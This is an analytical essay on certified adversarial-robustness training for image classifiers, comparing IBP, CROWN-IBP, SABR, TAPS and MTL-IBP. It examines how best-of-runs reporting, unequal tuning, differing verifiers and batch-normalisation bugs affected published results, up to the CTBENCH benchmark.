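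They tested four ramp-up lengths (10, 15, 30 and 60 epochs on MNIST and 30, 60, 90 and 120 on CIFAR-10) and three settings of κ (zero throughout, falling from 1 to 0, and falling from 1 to 0.5). With two methods and 18 architectures, the full grid at one radius requires 432 training runs. For each combination of method, ramp-up length and κ, they reported the best, median and worst verified error over a group of architectures.

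The main figure covers only eight medium-sized architectures for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues put the results for the smaller ones, ten for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, in the appendix, along with the exact numbers for one ramp-up length per dataset. The table shows verified errors from the appendix for κ falling from 1 to 0.5, the setting Gowal and colleagues had used.

| Benchmark and group | Method | Best | Median | Worst |
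|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.3, ten small | IBP | 10.37% | 12.78% | 21.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 9.90% | 11.98% | 19.56% |
| MNIST 0.3, eight medium | IBP | 11.23% | 11.71% | 12.40% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 8.19% | 9.20% | 9.51% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, nine small | IBP | 73.88% | 75.16% | 76.93% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 72.59% | 74.71% | 76.11% |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, eight medium | IBP | 74.84% | 75.59% | 97.93% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 73.48% | 74.69% | 76.66% |

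CROWN-IBP has the lower error in every pair here. Zhang and colleagues say its error is consistently lower, which is nearly true of the full results. Among the small MNIST networks at radius 0.4, however, the best IBP network had an error 0.12 points lower in one κ setting, and the median IBP network had an error 0.04 points lower in another.

The study also shows that CROWN-IBP improved smaller networks much less than the large network in the main results table. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with this κ setting, the median improved by 0.45 points for the small networks and 0.90 for the medium ones, compared with a gain of 3.13 points for the much larger network.

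The 97.93% result shows why the worst case is worth reporting. One IBP network classified clean images about as well as the median network, with an error of 54.12% against 54.41%, but had certificates for only about 2% of the test images. With κ at zero throughout, the worst IBP result for the same eight architectures was 73.82%. A user who tried a second value of κ would have avoided the failure, so it is better evidence of how much care IBP needs than of how well it can work.

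Gowal and colleagues had earlier called IBP stable. They trained their large network on MNIST ten times and plotted the median and quartiles of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. This tested only repeated runs of one tuned configuration. IBP can be stable across such runs and still be unstable when the architecture changes without retuning, which is what Zhang and colleagues tested.

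Zhang and colleagues also measured variation across repeated runs, but only for CROWN-IBP, with five runs for each of the ten small MNIST architectures. At radius 0.3, the standard deviation of the verified error ranged from 0.06 to 0.6 points across architectures, while the average ranged from 9.21% to 16.1%. For these networks, the choice of architecture mattered more than the seed. Without the same measurements for IBP, the experiment cannot show which method varies less between runs.

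### One schedule for two methods

Even in a comparison over many networks, the same training schedule may not suit both IBP and CROWN-IBP. For the large MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues first used the original IBP schedule of 100 epochs with a ramp-up of about 17. They then tried 200 epochs with a ramp-up of 50, a larger batch size and a lower learning rate. This reduced the verified error of CROWN-IBP from 12.84% to 12.06% at radius 0.4, but made IBP about one to two points worse.

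The main results use the new schedule for CROWN-IBP and the original one for IBP. The other two options would have given different gaps, as the table shows for κ falling from 1 to 0. The IBP range in the second row is estimated from the stated loss of one to two points.

| Schedule | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Lead of CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original for both | 14.80% | 12.84% | 1.96 points |
| New for both | about 15.8% to 16.8% | 12.06% | about 3.7 to 4.7 points |
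| The better one for each | 14.80% | 12.06% | 2.74 points |

CROWN-IBP wins in all three cases, but its lead roughly doubles when both methods use the schedule that suits CROWN-IBP. Using one schedule for every method can therefore favor a new method even though all are treated equally, because the researchers proposing it will usually have tuned the schedule on it. Letting each method use its better schedule avoids this problem if the researchers search equally hard for both.

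The study over many architectures used shared settings, and on MNIST it took its batch size and learning rate from the schedule that had made IBP worse on the large network. These settings may therefore explain part of CROWN-IBP's lead of two to three points on the medium MNIST networks. The study tested this only in part, because it varied the length of ramp-up but not the batch size or the initial learning rate. This is less of a concern on CIFAR-10, because a change of schedule on the large network had improved both methods by about a point.

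### Which networks should count

Reporting the best, median and worst of many networks is harder to manipulate than reporting one, but the best and worst scores depend on how many networks are trained. If scores came from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between best and worst would be 2.8σ for eight networks and 3.6σ for eighteen. Training more networks therefore tends to give a better best score and a worse worst score, even when the method is the same. The median does not systematically rise or fall with the number of networks, although with eight networks it is still imprecise.

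Who chooses the architectures matters more. There is no agreed population of networks to sample from, and the choice can change the result considerably. On MNIST at 0.3, in the κ setting of the table above, CROWN-IBP improved the best verified error by 0.47 points for the small architectures and by 3.04 points for the medium ones. An author could report only one group and still truthfully claim to have covered a range of networks. Zhang and colleagues reported both, so readers can see the difference, although the main figure shows the group with the larger gain.

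Their results for the three networks from the IBP paper show that even the ranking of the two methods can depend on network size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN-IBP had the lower verified error in every κ setting on the medium and large networks. On the small network, IBP had the lower verified error in two of the three settings, by 0.47 and 0.22 points, although its clean error was higher. For verified error at least, this contradicts their statement that CROWN-IBP outperformed IBP for every architecture and every κ.

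A more informative report would give the results for each architecture. The best IBP network and the best CROWN-IBP network may have different architectures, so the difference between their scores does not show the effect of the training method alone. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all eight medium architectures only once in 128 times, so even eight pairs could provide strong evidence. Readers could also use the individual scores to plot the expected best score from trying one to eight architectures, as in *Show Your Work*.

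A stronger objection to treating the median as a method's result is that hardly anyone would use the median network. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks at the same radius they tested at, and on MNIST they found severe overfitting at small radii. One medium network at radius 0.1 had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images and 5.63% on the test images. A small penalty on the weights reduced the test error to 3.60%. That two-point improvement is larger than any difference between the medians of IBP and CROWN-IBP at this radius. A summary of untuned networks shows how a method behaves when applied without much care, but it may be a poor guide to how the methods compare after competent tuning. Mao and colleagues in 2025 and Kaulen and colleagues in 2026 retuned CROWN-IBP alongside its rivals to answer that question.

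Zhang and colleagues did not base their main claims on the medians. They say that their small networks cannot reach state-of-the-art results, and their abstract and main table use only the large network from the IBP paper, on the grounds that it performs best in all settings. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's medium network had a lower verified error (53.68%) than its large one (55.19%). Using the medium network as the IBP baseline reduces CROWN-IBP's lead over the reruns from 9.16 points to 7.65.

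## 2021 to 2024: small gains on one shared network

The best CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 to 2020 took between 2,000 and 3,200 epochs to train. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) got better results from IBP in 160 epochs. They reported a training time of about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 101 processor-hours for CROWN-IBP as Zhang and colleagues had trained it. Later papers used the same training recipe and network, CNN7, and their results often differed by only a few tenths of a point.

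### How Shi and colleagues shortened IBP training

IBP needed a slow ramp-up partly because its intervals explode in an untrained network. From one layer to the next, their average width changes by the factor

(n/2) · E|W|

where n is the number of inputs per neuron, E|W| is the mean absolute weight, and the division by 2 reflects the ReLU, which halves the width on average. The usual random starting weights make this factor √n/4, or about 45 for a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n instead. The mean absolute weight is then 2/n, so the factor is exactly 1.

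IBP training also tends to switch neurons off. If a neuron's input is negative for every allowed perturbation, its output is always zero and its interval has no width, so the training loss rewards this state even though the neuron contributes nothing. Batch normalisation counteracts this by shifting and rescaling each neuron's inputs to a stable mean and spread. About 91% of the neurons in a CIFAR-10 network were permanently off without it, compared with about 76% with it. Earlier networks used it in only some layers or none, and Shi and colleagues added it to all the hidden layers.

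They also added two penalties to the loss during ramp-up. One applies when a layer's average interval becomes more than twice as wide as the input interval, and the other applies when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's output. Both decrease to zero as the radius grows to its target.

Shi and colleagues tested these changes with five runs per setting on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Mean certified accuracy was 30.57% for IBP without batch normalisation, 32.99% with it in every hidden layer, and 34.42% with the new starting weights and penalties as well. Batch normalisation accounts for 2.42 of the 3.85 points gained. Adding the new starting weights without the penalties lowered accuracy slightly, from 32.99% to 32.37%, so the weights helped only in combination with the penalties. The IBP and CROWN-IBP baselines that Shi and colleagues reran had the same batch normalisation,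 so their lead over IBP in the main table is 1.43 points.

### Why later papers used CNN7

CNN7 has five convolutional layers with 64 or 128 filters each, a fully connected layer with 512 neurons, and an output layer. Shi and colleagues took it from earlier work and added the missing batch normalisation. They compared it with two more elaborate designs, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the 160-epoch schedule, CNN7 reached 34.42%, Wide-ResNet 34.09%, and ResNeXt 33.09%.

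Mao and colleagues (2025) write that later papers adopted CNN7 because Shi and colleagues had found it uniformly better across settings. The advantage was nearly uniform, but with a shorter schedule of 70 epochs, Wide-ResNet was ahead by 0.10 points, less than the variation between seeds. The evidence comes from IBP and CROWN-IBP training, so it doesn't show that CNN7 is the best choice for later methods.

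A shared network prevents an author from getting better results simply by using a larger one, but the main results then no longer show whether a method's advantage carries over to other architectures. Shi and colleagues could still show that theirs did, because their recipe had a lower average verified error than both rerun baselines in all nine combinations of dataset, schedule and architecture for which they repeated the runs.

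### The average and the best of five

For CNN7 at 8/255, Shi and colleagues reported a mean verified error of 65.58% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points. They also reported the best run's error, 65.03%. That is a certified accuracy of 34.97%, so the other four runs must have averaged 34.28%. The abstract gives only the best run, and later papers quote that figure as the result for IBP.

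Shi and colleagues say they listed their best run because the main results in earlier papers had no repeats. But if an earlier figure comes from a single run, the natural comparison is with their average. The best of five runs exceeds a single run by 1.16 standard deviations on average, which would be 0.37 points here. The choice affects one comparison in their table, with a concurrent version of CROWN-IBP that used a different activation function and had a certified accuracy of 34.92%. Their best run beats that result by five test images, while their average is half a point below it. They describe the two methods as comparable.

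They were more restrained in choosing the penalty weight. They tried five values with five runs each. A weight of 1.0 gave higher certified accuracy (34.58%) and higher clean accuracy than the 0.5 in their main results. They kept 0.5 because they used it for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 setting and did not want to tune it separately for each.

### One figure per method

The next methods train on estimates of the worst-case loss that may be too low, rather than on a guaranteed upper bound. This constrains the network less and usually improves its clean accuracy, but makes the network harder to verify.

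*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which trains on a small box around the attacked image. SABR is the same as IBP when the box fills the whole allowed region, and becomes ordinary adversarial training when the box shrinks to a point.

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAPS and STAPS. TAPS switches from interval bounds to an attack partway through the network. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

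*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma et al., 2024) introduced MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss.

The table compares how the four papers arrived at their published figures. The "best of three" entries are based on a statement by Mao and colleagues (2025), and the tuning entries come from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Method | Runs behind the published figure | Verifier | Disclosed tuning objective |
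|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Shi and colleagues) | Best of five at 8/255; apparently one run on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | IBP bounds | None |
| SABR | Best of three | Complete (MN-BaB) | None |
| TAPS and STAPS | Best of three | Complete (MN-BaB) | None |
| MTL-IBP | Best of three | Complete | Sum of clean and certified accuracy |

Mao and colleagues (2025) say that all the literature results are the best of three runs, but this is wrong for IBP. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues used five runs and reported the mean and standard deviation as well as the best result. Their figures for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 come from an appendix table without repeats, and they state elsewhere in the appendix that each result comes from one run. The published figures for IBP, SABR and the others therefore don't all come from the same number of runs. At 8/255 this slightly favours IBP, the older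 method, because the best of five runs is expected to be about 0.1 points higher than the best of three, given the spread Shi and colleagues measured.

Best-of-three reporting also makes a published result hard to reproduce. Mao and colleagues (2025) write that rerunning the published settings, even in the original code, "hardly reproduces the same number". Müller and colleagues released their code, their settings and all their trained networks, so others can check the certificates and retrain the final configuration, but they can't tell how many configurations were tried before it.

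### Quoted baselines and different verifiers

Shi and colleagues reran IBP and CROWN-IBP on their own networks and quoted the other results. Müller and colleagues quoted the results for all the earlier methods in their main table, as did Mao and colleagues (2023). Müller and colleagues say they used the best result for each method on any architecture, but they missed at least one. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they list 53.97%, although Shi and colleagues had reported 56.39% for a version that keeps its linear bounds throughout training. SABR is still more than six points ahead of the higher figure.

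Some quoted figures are also hard to trace. For Tiny ImageNet, Müller and colleagues attribute certified accuracies of 17.87% for IBP and 17.93% for CROWN-IBP to Shi and colleagues. The best results in Shi and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet table are 17.64% and 17.19%, so the quoted figures may come from another version of that work.

The verifiers also differ. Shi and colleagues certified their networks with IBP bounds alone, while the later papers used complete verifiers. This difference probably matters little on MNIST at 0.3. Mao and colleagues (2023) trained their own IBP network and certified 93.15% of the images with a complete verifier, compared with the quoted 93.10%. Successful attacks on other images showed that no verifier could have certified more than 93.37% for that network. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the complete verifier added almost two points to the IBP network that Mao and colleagues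 tested in 2025, so part of the gap between IBP and its successors comes from verification.

### Eight scores for one method

Mao and colleagues (2023) trained and certified a TAPS network on MNIST at 0.3 for each of eight training attack settings, which used 1 to 100 steps and either one or three restarts. The certified accuracies range from 93.15% to 93.62% and average 93.46%. The figure in the main table is the highest of the eight.

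TAPS's published lead over SABR is 0.22 points, less than half the range between these settings. The average of the eight settings is only 0.06 points, or six test images, above SABR's 93.40%. With one restart, the scores are 93.36%, 93.15%, 93.62% and 93.46% as the number of steps rises. This looks more like chance than a trend, although Mao and colleagues (2023) conclude that a stronger attack slightly increases certified accuracy. If the strength of the attack makes no difference, the average is a better guide than the published score to what retraining would give, whether or not Mao and colleagues chose the setting for its score.

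They also varied the weight on the TAPS part of the loss, and certified accuracy again peaked at the setting in the main table. The pattern is more convincing here. A higher weight means that the interval bounds constrain the network less, and certified accuracy fell steadily above the chosen weight, to 93.02% at twice that weight and 82.67% at four times. They verified only part of the test set for the 82.67% figure.

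### The ladder of published results

The table lists the certified accuracies that each paper published for its own method. To help judge the gaps between them, one of the last two rows gives the range of standard deviations that Mao and colleagues (2025) measured over three seeds for their own versions of the five methods. The other gives the smallest gap between two networks that is significant at the 5% level, calculated from the number of images on which an average pair of Mao and colleagues' networks disagrees (about 163, 1,120 and 1,509).

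| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.10% | 34.97% | 52.85% |
| SABR | 93.40% | 35.13% | 62.84% |
| TAPS | 93.62% | 35.10% | 61.56% |
| STAPS | 93.51% | 34.65% | 62.98% |
| MTL-IBP | 93.62% | 35.44% | 63.24% |
| Standard deviation over seeds | 0.05–0.21 points | 0.18–0.62 points | 0.09–0.68 points |
| Gap needed for significance | 0.25 points | 0.66 points | 0.76 points |

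The thresholds are rough. Networks with similar training probably disagree on fewer images, which would make smaller gaps significant. But the thresholds leave out variation between seeds.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no step from one method to the next is large enough to show progress in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP is only 0.47 points above IBP, and STAPS is below IBP. Clean accuracy improved from 48.94% for IBP to 52.38% for SABR and 53.35% for MTL-IBP. Those gains are many times the variation between seeds, so the newer networks are better, but the improvement is in clean accuracy.

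On MNIST at 0.3, the gain of 0.52 points from IBP to TAPS is too large to be sampling error. SABR's gain of 0.30 points over IBP is just above the threshold, and TAPS's gain of 0.22 points over SABR is just below it. TAPS also has a lower clean accuracy than SABR, 97.94% against 98.75%, so it isn't clearly the better network even if the difference in certified accuracy is real. MTL-IBP matches the certified accuracy of TAPS, and its clean accuracy of 98.80% is slightly higher than SABR's.

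On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy was ten points above IBP's, a gap far too large for luck or the verifier to explain. SABR's lead over the best earlier result was 0.87 points. That result was 61.97%, from IBP-R, which adds an IBP-based penalty to adversarial training. COLT, a slow method from 2020 that trains the network in stages, had reached 60.5%. Certified accuracy rose by another 0.40 points from SABR to MTL-IBP, in two steps that are each well below the threshold.

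The choice of comparison also explains a claim by Müller and colleagues that SABR achieves relative improvements of more than 25% in some cases. For certified accuracy, improvements that large occur only at radius 8/255 and only against COLT and IBP-R, which do badly at that radius. Against IBP at the same radius, the relative improvement is less than 0.5%.

The table also leaves out other kinds of networks. SORTNET, whose neurons limit how much its output can change, had already reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, about five points more than any method in the table. Müller and colleagues list it in a separate table because it is an architecture, not a training method. At the other four benchmark settings, its certified accuracy is no higher than SABR's.

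### The case for reporting the best network

There is a reasonable argument for reporting the best run. If the aim is to find out how many images a CNN7 can be certified on, a single network is enough to prove that a level is attainable. Someone who wants to use a certified classifier would also choose the best one available.

These papers claim more than that. Müller and colleagues state in their abstract that SABR outperforms existing certified defences across datasets and perturbation sizes, which is a claim about a training method. Few people need another classifier for handwritten digits, so the networks matter mainly as evidence for such claims. The average and spread across runs are more informative evidence than the best run.

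The other argument is computing time. Shi and colleagues could do five runs partly because checking a network with IBP bounds is fast. Complete verification takes far longer, especially for networks that training has constrained less. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues (2023) took an average of 2.3 seconds per image to verify an IBP network, 6.9 seconds for one trained with the published TAPS setting and 817 seconds for one trained on the TAPS loss alone. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues (2025) needed about 330 hours to train and verify one network for each of the five methods in the ladder. Three seeds per method would take about six weeks on the same graphics processor.

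This explains why authors quote baselines and use few seeds, but not why they would leave out the mean. Authors who report the best of three certified accuracies have already computed all three, so reporting the mean and the spread would take no additional runs.

Verifying only 1,000 test images would reduce the compute needed for each repeat. But the standard error of the difference in certified accuracy between two typical networks at 8/255 would then be about 1.1 points, more than twice the gain from IBP to MTL-IBP.

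## 2024 and 2025: retuning every method in one codebase

The first large benchmark for certified defences used even fewer images. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, put more than twenty verification and training methods into one open-source toolbox. For CIFAR-10, they trained seven architectures, with 50 to about 200,000 neurons, twice each at 8/255, once on PGD-attacked images and once with CROWN-IBP. They ran every verifier on all fourteen networks, using the same 100 randomly drawn test images and a limit of 60 seconds per image.

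This design is useful for comparing verifiers because their results can differ greatly. On the largest network trained with CROWN-IBP, IBP certified 28 of the 100 images, while the complete verifiers certified none within the time limit. The design can't reliably compare certified training methods that rely on bound propagation, partly because CROWN-IBP was the only such method in the experiment. The sample is also too small, since a certified accuracy of 28% on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.5 points and MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP at this radius is half a point.

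Li and colleagues compiled a leaderboard of training methods from figures in peer-reviewed papers up to August 2022. Its best deterministic results are 93.20% on MNIST at 0.3 and 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Mao and colleagues call the benchmark outdated because it reports at most 89% and 51% in these two settings, while recent methods exceed 93% and 62%. The 89% and 51% are whole percentages, as scores on 100 images must be, so they probably come from the benchmark's own runs. The leaderboard was closer to the state of the art, but it predates SABR and later methods, and its figures reflect all the differences in verifiers and tuning between the papers it quoted.

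### One protocol for six methods

Mao and colleagues presented CTBENCH at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They implemented IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP in a single codebase, and released the code and the trained networks. Every method trains a CNN7 with a loss of the same form:

(1 − w) · (clean loss) + w · (robust loss) + (regularisation)

The weight w corresponds to 1 − κ in the loss of Gowal and colleagues. The methods differ mainly in the robust loss, which for IBP is the verified loss. The regularisation combines Shi and colleagues' ramp-up penalties with a penalty on the size of the network's weights.

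On each benchmark, all six methods use the same weight initialisation scheme, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Training takes 70 epochs on MNIST, 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. All main runs use one fixed seed.

Verification methods run in order of increasing compute: IBP bounds, then CROWN-IBP bounds, then the complete verifier MN-BaB, which handles only the images still undecided, with a limit of 1000 seconds each. Within a benchmark, Mao and colleagues ran every method on the same type of GPU, so the time limit allowed each one about the same amount of search.

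They tuned the remaining settings separately for each method. The table lists the main ones.

| Setting | Values searched | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the weight penalty | Six values from 0.000001 to 0.00005, and a seventh on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | All |
| Weight w on the robust loss | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | All |
| Training radius, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 only | 1, 1.25 or 1.5 times the test radius | All |
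| Size of the small box | The published value, raised in steps of 0.1 where certification lagged | SABR, STAPS |
| Gradient scale | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | TAPS, STAPS |
| Share of the IBP loss | Three values per benchmark | MTL-IBP |

The stated grid is not quite complete. It contains only positive values for the weight penalty, but the chosen value on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is zero for all six methods.

### Two faults in batch normalisation

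While building the library, Mao and colleagues found two errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each neuron's input and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, the layer normally computes both from the current batch of images and keeps running averages for use after training. In certified training, interval bounds and attacked images pass through the same layer as the clean images, and the bounds are usually normalised with the clean images' statistics.

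One error concerns gradient accumulation. If a batch does not fit into GPU memory, the program can process it in parts and add up the gradients before updating the weights. The earlier code normalised each part with that part's own statistics. With a batch of 128 images in four parts, for example, the means and standard deviations would come from only 32 images at a time, making them noisier. CTBENCH first runs the whole batch through the network to compute the statistics, then uses them for every part. This forward pass takes little compute compared with the rest of a training step.

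The other error affects methods that use an attack. The earlier code typically used the running averages when searching for the attack but the current batch's statistics when computing the clean loss. Suppose the running averages for a neuron are a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, while the current batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An input of 3 becomes (3 − 1)/2 = 1 during the attack and (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2 in the clean loss. The two losses therefore come from different networks, although the weights are the same.

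According to Mao and colleagues, this inconsistency prevented training with w between 0 and 1, so earlier work had to fix w at 1 and leave out the clean loss. CTBENCH uses the current batch's statistics for both. Once w could be tuned, a value below 1 worked best in seven of the thirty combinations of method and benchmark, all at the smaller radii (MNIST at 0.1, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet).

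Neither error invalidates a certificate, because the statistics are fixed once training ends and the verifier analyses the finished network. But the errors may have made some methods look worse than they are. Readers could not have noticed this from the papers, because finding such faults requires reading the code closely.

### Certified accuracy before and after

The table gives the published certified accuracy of each method, followed by the result from CTBENCH, in per cent.

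| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 97.95 → 98.26 | 93.10 → 93.80 | 52.85 → 55.99 | 34.97 → 35.28 | 17.87 → 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.76 → 98.21 | 92.98 → 93.90 | 53.97 → 57.11 | 33.38 → 32.59 | 17.93 → 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.22 → 98.40 | 93.40 → 93.68 | 62.84 → 63.61 | 35.13 → 35.34 | 20.46 → 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.39 → 98.52 | 93.62 → 93.95 | 61.56 → 61.27 | 35.10 → 35.25 | 20.82 → 21.58 |
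| STAPS | 98.37 → 98.47 | 93.51 → 93.64 | 62.98 → 64.21 | 34.65 → 35.11 | 22.16 → 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.38 → 98.37 | 93.62 → 93.90 | 63.24 → 64.41 | 35.44 → 35.41 | 26.09 → 27.73 |

Certified accuracy rose in 26 of the 30 cases. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP gained 0.70 points. It had trailed the best published result of any later method by 0.52 points, so the retuned IBP network beats every published figure in that column.

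Some rankings also changed. On MNIST at 0.3, SABR led IBP by 0.30 points in the published figures, but IBP leads by 0.12 after retuning. On Tiny ImageNet, CROWN-IBP trailed well behind SABR and TAPS in the published figures and now leads both.

Two of the four declines, both for MTL-IBP, are only 0.01 and 0.03 points. The largest, 0.79 points, is for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A stronger verifier could not have closed this gap, because attacks succeeded on enough images to limit the network's certified accuracy to at most 32.77%, below the published 33.38%. Clean accuracy was about two points higher than in the published result, so the new network trades some certified accuracy for clean accuracy. TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 lost 0.29 points of certified accuracy and 0.65 points of clean accuracy, so the published network is better on both measures.

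The published column also mixes architectures. Its 53.97% for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 matches the 46.03% verified error that Zhang and colleagues reported for the large network from the IBP paper. Shi and colleagues later reached 56.39% with CROWN-IBP, and the improvement over that figure is 0.72 points instead of 3.14.

### The gap between IBP and MTL-IBP

Mao and colleagues state in their abstract that the claimed advantage of recent algorithms "drops significantly" once the older baselines get the same treatment. Readers can check this in the table for the oldest and newest of the six methods. The last column uses averages over three seeds.

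| Benchmark | Published lead of MTL-IBP | Lead in CTBENCH | Lead in three-seed averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 points | 0.11 points | 0.06 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.10 points | 0.00 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points | 0.24 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points | 8.68 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points | 7.62 points |

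Published leads of about half a point shrank by roughly three quarters. Leads of eight points or more shrank by a fifth at 2/255 and hardly at all on Tiny ImageNet. In the body of the paper, Mao and colleagues limit their claim to large radii, which fits the data better than the unrestricted claim in the abstract. MNIST at 0.1 is the exception, because the lead shrank even though the radius is small. All six methods are so close to the ceiling there that no large lead is possible.

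Even the reduction at 2/255 is weak evidence about tuning, because about nine tenths of it comes from giving IBP a better verifier. Shi and colleagues certified the published IBP network with IBP bounds alone, whereas MTL-IBP's published figure came from a complete verifier. With IBP bounds alone, the retuned IBP network has a certified accuracy of 54.22%, which would leave MTL-IBP 10.19 points ahead, almost the same as in the literature. The new code and settings helped the two methods about equally, by 1.37 points for IBP and 1.17 for MTL-IBP.

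An even better verifier could not close the gap between the IBP and MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. Attacks show that the IBP network is robust on at most 56.10% of the test images, while the MTL-IBP network is certified on 64.41%. Their true robust accuracies therefore differ by at least 8.31 points.

At 8/255, the remaining lead of 0.13 points amounts to 13 test images. MTL-IBP still has clearly higher clean accuracy, at 54.28% against 48.51% for IBP. That difference grew from 4.41 points in the published figures to 5.77 in CTBENCH.

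### Averages over three seeds

Mao and colleagues repeated all thirty training runs with three seeds and reported means and standard deviations. Their means are higher than the published figures in 23 of the 30 cases, even though most of the published figures are the best of three runs.

They also write that the improvements exceed three standard deviations in most cases. By their figures, this is true of 15 of 30. Twelve of the 15 are for IBP, CROWN-IBP and SABR, the three oldest methods. None of the 15 is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where four of the six means are lower than the published results and the IBP mean is only 0.02 points higher.

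| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Published | Main run | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 34.97% | 35.28% | 34.99 ± 0.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 32.59% | 32.49 ± 0.18% |
| SABR | 35.13% | 35.34% | 34.97 ± 0.62% |
| TAPS | 35.10% | 35.25% | 34.89 ± 0.40% |
| STAPS | 34.65% | 35.11% | 35.32 ± 0.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.44% | 35.41% | 35.23 ± 0.18% |

STAPS ranks fifth in the main run but first on average. MTL-IBP's mean is 0.24 points above IBP's, with a standard error of about 0.19 points for the difference, so three seeds are too few to distinguish the two methods. Only CROWN-IBP clearly differs from the rest. At 2/255, however, MTL-IBP leads IBP by 8.68 points with a standard error of about 0.45, which is a large enough lead that more seeds aren't needed to confirm it.

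### Tuning or code

The improvements could come from better settings or from better code. Only IBP on MNIST at 0.3 has a reported result for the published settings run in the new code. Its certified accuracy rose from the published 93.10% to 93.18% with the new code, and to 93.80% after tuning.

Mao and colleagues warn against splitting the gain into 0.08 points from the code and 0.62 from tuning. They say that attempts at such a decomposition are "doomed to fail", mainly because the two changes interact. The old code did not allow values of w between 0 and 1, so part of the gain from tuning was possible only because of the fix. If someone finds a better configuration with w = 0.7, for example, the gain can't be divided between the setting and the code that made it usable.

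They also point out that published figures are hard to reproduce even with the same settings. A difference of 0.08 points is smaller than the 0.10-point standard deviation they measured across seeds for IBP on this benchmark.

These are good reasons to distrust the subtraction, but a better experiment is possible. In 23 of the 30 cases, the winning value of w was 1, which the old code supported. For those cases, a researcher could train with the old and the new code under both the old and the new settings, using several seeds for each of the four combinations. The results would show the effect of the code, the effect of the settings, and how much each depends on the other. The obstacles are computing time and the work of making both codebases accept the same settings.

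The MNIST example is also a poor guide to the other methods. IBP training doesn't use an attack, so the mismatch between attack and clean statistics should not have affected it. The faults could have affected SABR, TAPS or MTL-IBP more, but no figures are available for these methods' published settings in the new code.

A comparison on CNN5, a smaller five-layer network, suggests that the codebase can make a large difference. Mao and colleagues trained the network with CTBENCH and with the code of De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP.

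| Method | Certified accuracy, CTBENCH | Certified accuracy, De Palma and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 92.88% | 81.81% |
| SABR | 92.62% | 90.87% |
| MTL-IBP | 92.49% | 91.45% |

With the older code, MTL-IBP beats IBP by almost ten points, and with CTBENCH it trails by 0.39 points. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the code. Mao and colleagues say in the text that both codebases used settings tuned for CNN7, but the table's labels suggest that each codebase came with its own settings. If the settings came from tuning in CTBENCH, they may have suited that code better. Unsuitable settings are a plausible explanation for IBP's results in the older code, because its score there is very low and its clean accuracy is also five points lower.

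### How equal the treatment was

A common codebase removes differences in verifier, architecture and seed, but the methods did not all receive the same amount of tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the stated grid contains 84 combinations for IBP, 252 for MTL-IBP and 504 for TAPS, because the newer methods have additional settings. Training and verifying one MTL-IBP network takes about 85 hours, so all 252 combinations would take one GPU almost two and a half years. Mao and colleagues say they used human knowledge to narrow the search, but do not report how many configurations they trained for each method. Readers therefore cannot draw the curves of expected score against tuning budget described in *Show Your Work*.

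Human judgment also guided the tuning differently for each method. Mao and colleagues mostly used a single-step attack for MTL-IBP, because they had found that more steps lowered its certified accuracy, but mostly kept stronger attacks for the other attack-based methods. They averaged the weights during training for methods such as MTL-IBP that lack a measure for choosing the best epoch. For SABR and TAPS, they kept several published values and adjusted others only when the results looked poor. Each choice is sensible if the goal is to get the best network from each method, but a researcher with different intuitions could have reached different rankings where the gaps are small.

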